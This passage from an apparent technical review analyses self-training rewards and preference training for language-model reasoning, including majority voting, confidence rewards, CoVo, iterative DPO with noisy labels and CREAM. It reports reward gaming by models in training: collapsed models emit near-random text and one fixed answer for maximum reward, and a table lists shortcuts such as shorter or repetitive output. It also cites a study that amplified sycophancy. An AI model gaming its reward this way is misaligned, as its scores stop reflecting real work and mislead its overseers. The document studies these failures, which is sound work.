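The first factor reduces the reward when few rollouts agree on the answer, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The weights $w_j$ are larger for early steps, where the model describes the image. Training combines this step reward with a reward for agreement on the final answer, and gradually increases the step reward's share to 70%.

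The full method raised accuracy on all eight benchmarks, by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Most of this gain came from agreement on answers, which alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points. Adding the step reward brought the average gain to 1.5 points, with losses on two benchmarks, and the step reward alone gave less than 0.2 points. Differences this small could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

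The reward also probably doesn't measure the quality of reasoning, because its formula ignores word order. A step's vector is the average of its tokens' input embeddings, which don't depend on the surrounding words. "A is taller than B" therefore gets almost the same vector as "B is taller than A", so a step that reverses a comparison can still match the typical step almost perfectly.

Each rollout also helps define the typical step it is compared with. In a group of two, if the vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $c$, then each has a similarity to their average of

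$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

Two unrelated steps ($c=0$) would both score 0.71. The two scores are always equal, so comparing them can't show which step is better. Groups this small were common because the average group grew to only two or three rollouts during training.

Sunil and colleagues found that steps became more similar during training, which the reward encourages whether or not the steps are valid. They warn that the method may reinforce consistent but incorrect reasoning when the most common answer is wrong.

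## Training runs that reward confidence or agreement

A model can also train on its own outputs without judging them, using rewards for being confident or agreeing with itself. The sharpening theorem of He and colleagues implies that such training concentrates probability on answers the model already prefers. They also measured accuracy in training runs.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on about 17,000 competition problems from the DAPO collection. They used majority-vote rewards with eight rollouts per problem. For comparison, they also trained the model on the true answers. They measured accuracy on three other sets of competition problems, averaging over 32 solutions to each problem.

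At first, majority-vote training matched training on true answers and sometimes beat it. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, but nearly every setting affected only when accuracy began to fall. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but it lasted a full pass through the data with eight. The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

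More rollouts probably sped up the collapse because the vote then settled on the model's most frequent answer more consistently. The effect of mini-batch size is harder to interpret. With the smallest size, the model collapsed within 20 steps, which He and colleagues attribute to stale rewards, computed before the latest updates. But each of those steps contained 64 updates instead of one, so 20 steps could include 1,280 updates, more than in the longest stable run. Stale rewards may therefore not have been the cause.

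The results also depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a Qwen model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on reasoning traces kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, so larger models were not necessarily more stable. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also tended to gain more from separate training on true answers.

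### How majority voting goes wrong

The sharpening theorem doesn't predict a collapse this severe, because a model that kept its initial majority answers would end up as accurate as those answers, which is usually an improvement. He and colleagues count a model as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Once all rollouts agree, this means fewer than 1% of the majority answers are right, so many of them must have changed from right to wrong.

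A less extreme fall in the share of correct rewards is ambiguous, because it can happen even if the votes are no worse than before. When the majority answer is wrong, rollouts with other wrong answers still correctly get zero reward. As the rollouts come to agree, fewer of them get these correct zeros, so the share of correct rewards falls.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) measured the votes' accuracy directly and found that it fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply. This is score drift, since the same voting rule was producing worse labels. Masking the wrong labels stabilised training, which suggests that they caused the collapse. But masking requires the true answers, so it can help diagnose the collapse but can't prevent it when training on unlabeled problems.

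In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 rollouts per problem. On two easier training sets, the model's best accuracy on separate competition problems was about the same as when it trained on true answers. On the harder DAPO set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final level reached with true answers, and then fell as the model collapsed. During the fall, the reward jumped and the model's outputs diverged sharply from the original model's.

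After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because the rollouts always agree. Memorising particular answers can't explain the decline, which began about halfway through the first pass over the 17,398 problems (at 16 per step), before the model had seen any problem twice.

In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority votes as fixed labels throughout training. Training remained stable and reached similar accuracy. The fixed labels contained mistakes too, but a model that gave every problem the same answer would match very few of them. Wrong labels alone were therefore not enough to cause the collapse in this experiment; the model also had to be able to change the labels by changing its answers.

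A labeled validation set containing 1% of DAPO was enough to choose a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three passes. This worked even when the researchers identified easy problems by how strongly the rollouts agreed, a method that requires no true answers.

### How other rewards fail

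He and colleagues also compared majority voting with four rewards based on token probabilities, tuning the settings for each. All five encourage certainty, but they leave the model different ways to earn more reward without reasoning better.

| Reward | A way to raise it without better reasoning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Give the same answer more often | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Make unlikely tokens even less likely | Gradual decline |
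| Probability of the whole response | Write less | Ever shorter answers |
| Average log-probability | Add predictable text | Repetition |
| Negative entropy | Add predictable text | Repetition |

Rewarding the probability of the whole response favours short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 50-token response scores 0.077 and a 100-token response scores 0.006, so the model can increase its reward thirteenfold by leaving out half of its working.

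Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but rewards repetition. For example, a 200-token solution might have an average log-probability of −0.30. If the model then repeats itself for another 200 tokens, which are easy to predict and average −0.01, the score for the whole response rises to −0.155. Negative entropy also rewards repetition, because the next token is easy to predict in repeated text.

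Self-certainty is an average too, but it declined much more slowly, probably because it compares the model's distribution with a uniform one over the whole vocabulary, so the many thousands of unlikely tokens dominate the score. A model that splits its probability between two words can score almost as high as one that puts nearly all of it on a single word, so there is less pressure on the model to eliminate plausible alternatives. Self-certainty was also less sensitive than the other rewards to the mini-batch size and the number of rollouts, but it improved the model less.

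He et al. conclude that every such reward eventually leads to collapse. Their evidence is weaker for self-certainty, which did not collapse within one pass through the data. The 1,000-step result shows that majority voting collapsed even with careful tuning, but it doesn't establish how long training could last with the gentlest of the other rewards.

Basing the reward on a check instead of confidence gave better results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models judged their own expressions, and the share of correct rewards fell at around step 200, then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both judging prompts, but the base version succeeded with only one. Checking an expression takes only simple arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to long proofs.

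### Training on one problem at a time

To test whether these rewards correct mistakes or only strengthen existing preferences, He et al. trained 25 copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, each on a single MATH problem repeated 100 times. The reward was the average log-probability of the response. They then checked each copy's answer under greedy decoding.

Of the 25 answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. In the other 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave. The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually right. In the two corrected cases it was, even though the model's initial answer was wrong, so training brought out a solution in which the model was already more confident.

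The researchers next trained the model on six problems, again one at a time, for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. In these runs, the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. This shows that becoming more confident on one problem can help a model with another, even when it is learning the wrong answer to the first.

But the two test problems were the ones that training had corrected in the earlier experiment, so sharpening was already known to help on them. A random selection would have included problems on which the model's confidence favoured a wrong answer, and those might have got worse. The experiment shows that sharpening can spread between problems, but not that its average effect is good.

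A broader test was more encouraging. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, none of the majority votes were right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. The model may have learned something useful besides the answers, such as how to finish a solution in the expected format. Or the wrong votes may have pushed the model in different directions and partly cancelled out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) investigates the second explanation by examining whether the errors in majority-vote rewards share a component across a batch of problems.

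Training can also make a model more accurate than its initial majority vote. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without showing it the answers. Single rollouts then averaged 68.1%, while a majority vote over 1,024 rollouts from the original model had scored 50.8%. If training had sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, accuracy would have stopped near 50.8%. The gap is about five problems, so its exact size is uncertain, but improvement on some problems evidently helped with others.

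### Why small datasets avoided collapse

If learning spreads between problems, the number of problems should affect the outcome. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while in runs with 512 or more, reward rose and accuracy fell. When the experiment was repeated three times at each of two sizes, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed and all of those with 512 did. Every run lasted 600 steps, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

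Part of the explanation is that learning almost stops once the model's rollouts agree on every problem in a small training set. Rollouts that agree earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favor any of them over the others. With 32 problems, the model soon reaches this point on all of them. Shafayat and colleagues give this explanation for the stability they saw when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

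With a large dataset, training keeps reaching problems on which the rollouts still give different answers. The model can learn to agree with itself on each problem separately, or it can learn a habit that produces agreement everywhere, such as always giving the same answer. The advantage of this shortcut grows with the number of problems.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses the shortcut mathematically. In Ding's model, problems share some parameters, so an update on one problem slightly changes the answers to the others. If a small change pushes many problems toward a common answer, majority voting rewards it on all of them and the change grows. Collapse begins above a critical number of problems $N_c$, which depends on the strength $\lambda$ of the link between problems:

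$$N_c\propto\frac{1}{\lambda^2},$$

up to a logarithmic correction. Halving the strength of the link therefore lets training use about four times as many problems before it becomes unstable. Simulations confirmed this relationship and showed no collapse when the model was confident at the start.

Ding then tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Removing the shared direction, along which an update affects all problems at once, prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. This experiment is stronger evidence about the cause of collapse than a comparison of dataset sizes, although a large language model may have many shared directions that are harder to isolate.

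He and colleagues offer the related explanation that small datasets change the model only locally. After 600 steps with 32 problems, the model's outputs diverged from the original model's by 0.057, and with 512 problems by about twice that. This fits their explanation, but the larger divergence could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

### Scoring the path to an answer

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on voting by using the steps before the answer. They noticed that traces with right answers tend to move toward those answers early and consistently, while traces with wrong answers shift between answers for longer. Their method, CoVo, rewards early and consistent movement toward the final answer.

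CoVo collects the different answers from several rollouts. At each point in a trace, it measures how readily the model would produce each of these answers if it stopped reasoning there. If $s_i$ is the problem and the first $i$ steps, the distance to an answer $a$ is

$$d(s_i,a)=-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{j=1}^{|a|}\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_i,a_{<j}),$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A likelier answer is closer. Consistency, $C$, is the share of points at which the trace's own answer is the closest. Volatility, $V$, is the position of the last point at which another answer is closer, as a fraction of the number of points.

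Suppose a trace has ten points, numbered from 0 to 9. If another answer is closer only at points 0 and 1, consistency is 0.8 and volatility is 0.1. If another answer is closer at points 0 and 9 instead, consistency is still 0.8 but volatility is 0.9. All $G$ traces with the same final answer then receive the same reward,

$$r=\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{G} C_i\cos V_i\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{G} C_i\sin V_i\Big)^2},$$

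plus a bonus for less predictable text, which is meant to keep the rollouts varied.

This reward doesn't always fall as volatility rises, although Zhang, Yao and colleagues state that it does. For a single trace the formula reduces to $r=C$, so volatility has no effect. Two traces that both have a consistency of 0.8 receive 0.74 if their volatilities are 0.1 and 0.9, but 0.80 if both volatilities are 0.9. The formula lowers the reward when traces differ in volatility, so a group whose traces all waver until the end can score as high as a group whose traces never waver late.

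Because traces with the same answer share a reward, CoVo also can't favour a sound trace over a flawed one with the same answer, except through the bonus. It also doesn't remove the incentive behind the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed. Zhang, Yao and colleagues criticise majority voting because a model could earn full reward by answering "0" to everything. That model would also have perfect consistency, since "0" would be the closest answer at every point.

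In experiments, CoVo did about as well as training on true answers. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% with CoVo, 51.0% with majority voting and 51.8% with GRPO on true answers. Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2%, 67.8% and 67.4% respectively. These are differences of one to four problems out of 500. Over all seven benchmarks, CoVo's average advantage over majority voting was 0.3 points for the Llama model and 0.6 for the Qwen model, and a single AMC problem accounts for more than half of the Qwen advantage. The experiments show that the method can work without labels, but they give little reason to think that looking at the steps made the reward more accurate.

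### The gap over several rounds

Between training rounds, Song and colleagues measured the generation–verification gap, which shows how much a model could still gain from its own scores. They tested four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K. In each round, a model wrote solutions, reasoned about whether each was right, and trained on the ones it accepted.

The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four model sizes. When the 7B model scored solutions by the probability of the word "Correct", the gap nearly vanished after one round. The same pattern appeared on MATH. In the first round, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models rose by more than the gap because they learned the required answer format.

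The solutions also became less varied. Song and colleagues tracked this with pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ rollouts is right. Over the rounds, pass@$k$ rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, because the models stopped finding some right answers that they had found only occasionally.

An example with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose training raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 95% on one problem and lowers it from 5% to 0.5% on the other. The average accuracy of a single rollout rises from 33% to 48%. But pass@64 falls from 98% to 64%, because 64 attempts nearly always included a right answer to the second problem before training and usually don't afterwards.

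The gap can vanish even if the scores haven't gotten worse. It vanishes when the judge can no longer separate right from wrong solutions, but also when the solutions to each problem are all right or all wrong, because even a perfect judge then has nothing to choose between. The loss of variety suggests that the second cause was at least part of the reason.

### Slower gains with an exact checker

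*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) shows that progress can slow even without scoring errors. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs that transform text, such as extracting a surname from a full name. An interpreter ran each program and checked its output exactly, and the model trained only on the programs that passed. The procedure had two rounds, and Strozzi repeated it four times.

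On easy tasks, the share solved within eight attempts rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8 points. The gains slowed in all four repetitions, but the model had not fully plateaued on the hard tasks by the second round.

The table gives results from one repetition, before training and after both rounds.

| Tasks | Model | Solved within 8 attempts | Solved within 64 attempts |
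|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Original | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easy | Trained | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | Original | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Hard | Trained | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the original with eight attempts but worse with 64, in every repetition. This is the loss of variety that Song and colleagues found, but here the checker never accepted a wrong program. It happened even though the passing programs used for training became more varied, so varied training data doesn't guarantee a varied model. The average number of different solutions per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1.

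Strozzi tested one small model on one kind of task, so other models may slow down at different rates. Still, the result shows that neither a plateau nor a loss of variety proves score drift. The majority-vote experiments provide better evidence of drift because accuracy fell while the reward rose, and training on true answers did not produce the same fall.

### Repeated training without self-scores

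The collapses may also happen because any tendency grows when a model repeatedly trains on its own outputs. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a low opinion of human nature. They first trained models to have a trait, then trained each new generation on the previous one's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength out of 100, and the researchers counted an increase of at least 15 points by a later generation as amplification.

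When training only imitated the earlier outputs, the traits usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 runs on model-written documents, only 12 amplified a trait. Most cases were also fragile. When Roe and colleagues repeated one case of growing optimism ten times with new random seeds, the trait never grew. Each generation restarted from the original model, so only the text passed to the next.

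DPO gave a different result. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, so every pair favoured the newer model's style. Traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings when each round continued from the previous round's weights, and became extreme in some runs. Responses generally remained coherent, but sentences became much shorter in some runs. Amplification mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

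These results suggest that errors don't have to compound when a model learns from its own text. They are less reassuring about self-rewarding, which often uses DPO and usually starts each round from the previous round's weights. An important difference is that a self-rewarding model normally writes both responses in a pair and uses its own scores to decide which is chosen and which is rejected. The model might favour a different trait in each round, or none. But if it consistently prefers the same kind of mistake, its preference pairs will push training in the same direction each round, much as the pairs did in Roe and colleagues' DPO runs.

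## Preference training on wrongly labelled reasoning

When a self-rewarding model gives the worse step or trace in a preference pair the higher score, the pair is mislabelled, and DPO trains on it like any other. The damage depends more on whether the errors are random than on how many there are.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Take pairs of one kind, for instance pairs in which one step has a sign error and the other is sound. Let $m$ be the DPO margin, meaning the log-ratio $h$ of the better step minus that of the worse one. If a share $e$ of these pairs have their labels swapped at random, the average loss is

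$$L(m)=-(1-e)\log\sigma(m)-e\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m)-(1-e)$, so training stops at

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

| Share of labels swapped | Margin at which training stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.85 |

The limit arises because DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the model ranks against the label. A correct label raises the margin $m$ with weight $\sigma(-m)$, and a wrong label lowers it with weight $\sigma(m)$. At a margin of 2.2, these weights are about 0.1 and 0.9, so it takes nine correct labels to offset one wrong one.

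Many training runs will end before they reach the limit. The log-ratio includes the factor $\beta$, which is often 0.1. At that value, a margin of 2.2 means that the odds of the better step against the worse one have grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, or 3.5 billion, relative to the reference model. Long before that point, random errors weaken the push toward the better step. At a margin of zero, the average push is $1-2e$ times as strong as with perfect labels, or 80% as strong at $e=0.1$ and 40% at $e=0.3$. To compensate at $e=0.3$, training needs roughly six times as many pairs ($1/0.4^2$).

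When $e$ is above 0.5, the limit is negative and the model learns the wrong preference. A judge can be quite accurate overall and still mislabel more than half the pairs of one kind. Suppose 10 labels in 100 are wrong, and 90 of the pairs are ordinary while 10 are unusual in a way the model can recognise. The table gives the margin at which training stops.

| Where the 10 wrong labels fall | Ordinary pairs | Unusual pairs |
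|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 on ordinary pairs, 8 on unusual ones | 3.8 | −1.4 |

The overall error rate is 10% in both rows, but when the errors are concentrated in unusual pairs, the model learns to prefer the worse step in those pairs. More labels from the same judge would not help, because they would repeat the error.

### Blaming one step or the whole trace

A label's effect also depends on how much text it covers. Suppose a ten-step trace goes wrong at step 7 and so reaches a wrong answer. The table shows which steps training makes less likely when a "rejected" label applies to the whole trace and when it applies to step 7 alone.

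| Part of the trace | Label on the whole trace | Label on step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 6, all sound | pushed down | no direct effect |
| Step 7, the error | pushed down | pushed down |
| Steps 8 to 10, built on the error | pushed down | no direct effect |

One reason *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives for training on steps is that a wrong solution may share a long correct opening with a right one. However, DPO doesn't penalize the opening if it matches word for word in both solutions. The log-probability of a trace is a sum over its tokens, so identical openings contribute the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel in the margin. DPO can penalize correct steps when the two traces express the same steps in different words, as independently sampled solutions usually do.

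Over many pairs, some of the penalties wrongly applied to correct steps average out. A correct way of expanding a bracket appears in both chosen and rejected traces, so the updates for and against it partly cancel, while a sign error appears mostly in rejected traces and is mostly penalized. Labels on whole traces therefore act like noisy labels on steps. A model can still learn from them which steps are correct, but it needs more data.

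A wrong label on a single step does less damage than one on a whole trace, but step-level training uses many more labels. If each step label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 65% of ten-step traces will have at least one wrong label. The judge must also choose between steps that often differ very little, so a 10% error rate is optimistic.

### A baseline with true answers

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat with repeated rounds of DPO on about 7,500 GSM8K problems, using an answer key to label the solutions. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers paired solutions that had the right answer with solutions that didn't, which produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

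Over four rounds, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and finally 81.6%. The last gain amounts to about seven test problems. The first round removed 39% of the remaining errors and the fourth less than 3%, so the shrinking room for improvement doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Pang and colleagues suspect that reusing the same problems limits how high accuracy can go. As in Strozzi's runs with an exact checker, the gains shrank even though no self-scores were involved.

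Ordinary DPO did much worse on the same first-round pairs, reaching 61.8%. The chosen solutions became less likely during training. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the log-probability of the chosen solution falls by 5 and that of the rejected one by 30, the margin with $\beta=0.1$ is 2.5. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.08, even though the chosen solution is about 150 times less likely than before. The probability lost by both solutions goes to text that no label covers.

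To prevent this, Pang and colleagues added a term that directly rewards the likelihood of the chosen solution $y_w$, divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

With this term, the chosen solutions became more likely, and first-round accuracy was 73.1%. Imitating the chosen solutions without DPO gave 65.2%, so both parts of the loss evidently mattered. Accuracy was apparently lower without DPO because imitation also made the rejected solutions, which resemble the chosen ones, more likely.

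Adding a likelihood term to DPO is riskier when labels come from the model's own scores than when they come from an answer key. If a label is wrong, plain DPO raises the probability of the worse trace only relative to the better one, whereas the likelihood term directly trains the model to write the worse trace. Even with an answer key, the term trains the model to imitate any flawed solution that happens to end in the right answer.

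### Renewing the reference model

Pang and colleagues found that a second round gave higher accuracy (78.0%) than doubling the number of pairs in the first (74.8%). A new round supplies fresh solutions from a better model. In their method, it also makes the latest model the reference against which DPO measures change.

With a fixed reference, the margin limit applies to the total change since the start of training. Renewing the reference each round sets the margin back to zero, so the limit applies to each round separately and the changes add up. If every round reaches its limit and the judge keeps making the same mistakes, the total margin after three rounds with 30% of labels wrong is 2.5, which is more than a fixed reference would allow with only 10% wrong. With 70% wrong, it is −2.5. Renewal therefore removes the limit that noisy labels would otherwise put on the total change. This is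 useful where most labels are right, but where most are wrong, the model can move further in the wrong direction each round.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, argue that label errors accumulate through the reference model. They ran three rounds of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B using chat data. After each round, they had a separate reward model label new responses, then swapped 10% of the labels at random. Response quality peaked in the second round and fell in the third.

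Random swaps at that rate should weaken learning without reversing it, so they don't explain the fall alone. Systematic flaws in the reward model's own labels could explain it, and so could the repeated loss of probability that Pang and colleagues saw. Fu and Xue propose using a weighted average of all earlier models as the reference, which restores part of the tie to those models. The final model beat the fine-tuned starting model in 63.0% of comparisons when most of the weight fell on one model, and in 68.4% when the weight was spread more evenly.

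### Labels from the model's own log-ratio

In those experiments the labels came from outside the model. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, studied a form of self-rewarding in which the model's log-ratio supplies them. They chose it because models with about 7 billion parameters are poor judges when prompted. The model $\pi_t$ writes five responses to each prompt, and the label favours response $y$ over $y'$ when

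$$\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\ \ge\ \log\frac{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The highest- and lowest-ranked responses form a preference pair. These are whole answers to questions about science, everyday knowledge and grade-school mathematics, so the method doesn't score individual steps.

The first labels contain some outside information, because the model trained on 3,400 human-written examples before the first round and the log-ratio measures how much that training raised the probability of each response. After that, the rule confirms the model's own preferences. Wang and colleagues derive it as the labelling that minimizes the DPO loss while the model stays fixed, so if the model ranks a flawed answer above a sound one, the label does too. This means $e$ is 1 for exactly the pairs the model gets wrong and 0 for all others. Training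 strengthens right and wrong preferences alike, and a wrong one can change only as a side effect of updates on other pairs.

They also prove that alternating between labelling and training converges. The theorem is about the loss, so it also holds for a model that converges to repeating its own mistakes.

CREAM adds a check against the previous round. The previous model ranks the same five responses, which make ten pairs. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then uses each pair in both directions, with different weights:

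$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w).$$

This deliberately swaps labels with $e=1-C$, so the margin stops growing at $\log(C/(1-C))$. The model can no longer become increasingly certain of a preference just because it already has it.

The table compares CREAM with training on the same kind of labels without the check. The model was Llama-3. M1 is that model after training on the human-written examples. The average covers five benchmarks, including GSM8K.

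| Model | No check: average | No check: GSM8K | CREAM: average | CREAM: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 80.2% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 78.4% |
| M2 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 81.7% | 81.0% |
| M3 | 80.7% | 77.5% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| M4 | 79.3% | 75.8% | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| M5 | 75.6% | 64.2% | 83.1% | 81.7% |
| M6 | 68.6% | 59.3% | 82.7% | 82.5% |

Without the check, accuracy peaked after one round of self-labelling and then fell faster and faster. CREAM improved until M4 and then lost about a point. The gap between the two at M6 is far too large to be chance and is good evidence that unchecked self-confirmation caused much of the decline.

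The results provide less evidence on whether consistency is a good estimate of accuracy. Between M2 and M3 the consistency rate was 0.92, which allows a margin of 2.4. The model's rankings were right no more than about 70% of the time, which would justify a margin of only 0.85. Successive models share many of their mistakes, so they agree more often than they are right. The method also uses a single average for the whole round, so it treats pairs on which the two models disagree the same as pairs on which they agree. Still, the computed rate did better than a hand-picked constant, which gave 81.3% at M3.

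Wang and colleagues report the first round's consistency rate as 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another, and they call the lower figure acceptable. But a rate of 0.39 gives the reversed labels a weight of 0.61, so the update would push the model toward the opposite of its own ranking. Such a low rate is plausible because in this round the method compares the log-ratio with a ranking by the original model's likelihood, which enters the log-ratio with a minus sign. If CREAM used 0.39, its first gain came from training mostly on reversed labels.

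With Llama-2, a weaker model, CREAM's check mainly kept the model from getting worse by softening bad labels. Average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds without the check, but ended at 50.5% with it. Accuracy reached 59.4% when the labels came from an external reward model and the benchmarks' own answers, which contained information that softening bad labels could not supply.

### Requiring two self-scores to agree

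*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared Mistral-7B's preferences as a prompted judge with those from its own log-ratio during ordinary self-rewarding. The two sets of preferences disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third.

Two coin flips would disagree about as often. If the judge is right with probability $a$, the log-ratio is right with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

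$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)=\tfrac12+2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right).$$

The judge and the log-ratio would disagree on half of the pairs only if at least one of them were guessing. The judge probably was, since it scored only about 50% on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgments. The two disagreed nearly as often on pairs that the model had just trained on. On those pairs the log-ratio mostly reproduces the judge's labels from the previous round, so after one update the judge was contradicting about half of its own earlier labels.

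Zhou and colleagues propose training the two scores to agree and applying DPO only to pairs on which the scores agree. Selecting such pairs can improve the labels considerably. If two scores with independent errors are right 70% and 60% of the time, they agree on 54% of pairs, and 78% of the labels on those pairs are right. The benefit disappears when the two scores make the same mistakes, which training them to agree could easily cause. That apparently didn't happen in this experiment, because labels on which both scores agreed were more accurate than those from either score alone. For the instruction-trained version of Mistral, the accuracy of the agreed labels also rose from round to round.

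The method raised the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on chat prompts from 10.8% to 24.9% in three rounds, while ordinary self-rewarding produced no net gain. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, going from 36.6% to 36.5%. The training prompts contained little mathematics, so the result leaves open whether agreement between self-scores would help with reasoning. But chat performance can improve a lot without any gain in reasoning, as it also did in the original self-rewarding experiment.

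### Labels from a weaker model

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested DPO on reasoning with labels that were wrong in realistic ways. A model with 2 billion parameters wrote the GSM8K solutions used for the initial training of a model with 7 billion. A version of the smaller model trained as a classifier then labelled the larger model's own solutions. These labels aren't self-scores, but their errors likewise come from what the labelling model fails to understand.

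Accuracy was 35.9% after the first round of DPO and fell to 35.2%, 34.6% and 34.1% over the next three rounds. Ye and colleagues had kept only the 15% of labels in which the classifier was most confident. Training on all the labels gave about 32% after one round, so the classifier's confidence was somewhat informative. DPO improved the same starting model when the labels came from true answers, so the problem was either the labels or how DPO used them.

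Three versions of DPO designed for noisy labels also lost accuracy over the four rounds. The best of them, cDPO, fell only from 35.9% to 35.3%. It assumes a fixed rate of swapped labels and uses the same two-way loss as CREAM. Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods do poorly because they assume errors are random, while the small model's errors are systematic. This fits the margin formula, in which smoothing limits how strong a preference can become but can't correct a wrong one.

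A larger $\beta$ also limits the damage. For a given error rate, the change in log-probabilities at which training stops is proportional to $1/\beta$, so raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 makes this change ten times smaller. In the experiments, unreliable labels did harm when $\beta$ was small and helped only when $\beta$ was suitably large. But a large $\beta$ also stopped the model from unlearning mistakes it had picked up from the small model's solutions. With labels from true answers, smaller values of $\beta$ worked better.

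The weak labels were still useful for choosing training data. Ye and colleagues had the classifier decide whether a new solution should replace an old one in the training set, then retrained the larger model from scratch on the revised set. Accuracy rose from 36.5% after one round to 38.5% after three, then fell to 37.9%. A wrong decision puts one bad solution into the training set, but retraining from scratch keeps earlier mistakes from carrying over in the model's weights.

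### Corrupted answers and heavy sampling

The more solutions a procedure samples in search of one that passes, the more likely it is to find one that matches a wrong label. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mining or Synthesis?* by replacing 20% of the answers in a mathematics training set with "0". They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write either 2 or 16 solutions per problem, then used a solution that matched the label as the chosen trace and a random one that didn't as the rejected trace.

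| Solutions per problem | Corrupted problems with a match | Training pairs | Pairs in which a false "0" is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3% | 3,722 | 9% |
| 16 | 28.1% | 14,823 | 15% |

The last column follows from the published counts. Each round used 40,000 problems, so 8,000 had a false answer, and 28.1% of these is about 2,250 pairs. Adding this to four fifths of the pairs from an uncorrupted run gives the published total.

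The number of attempts is enough to explain the match rates. If every solution has a 2% chance of ending in "0", at least one does so in 4% of problems with two attempts and in 28% with sixteen. Rao and colleagues describe heavy sampling as adversarial mining of the label errors, but the model didn't have to learn to exploit the false labels to match more of them.

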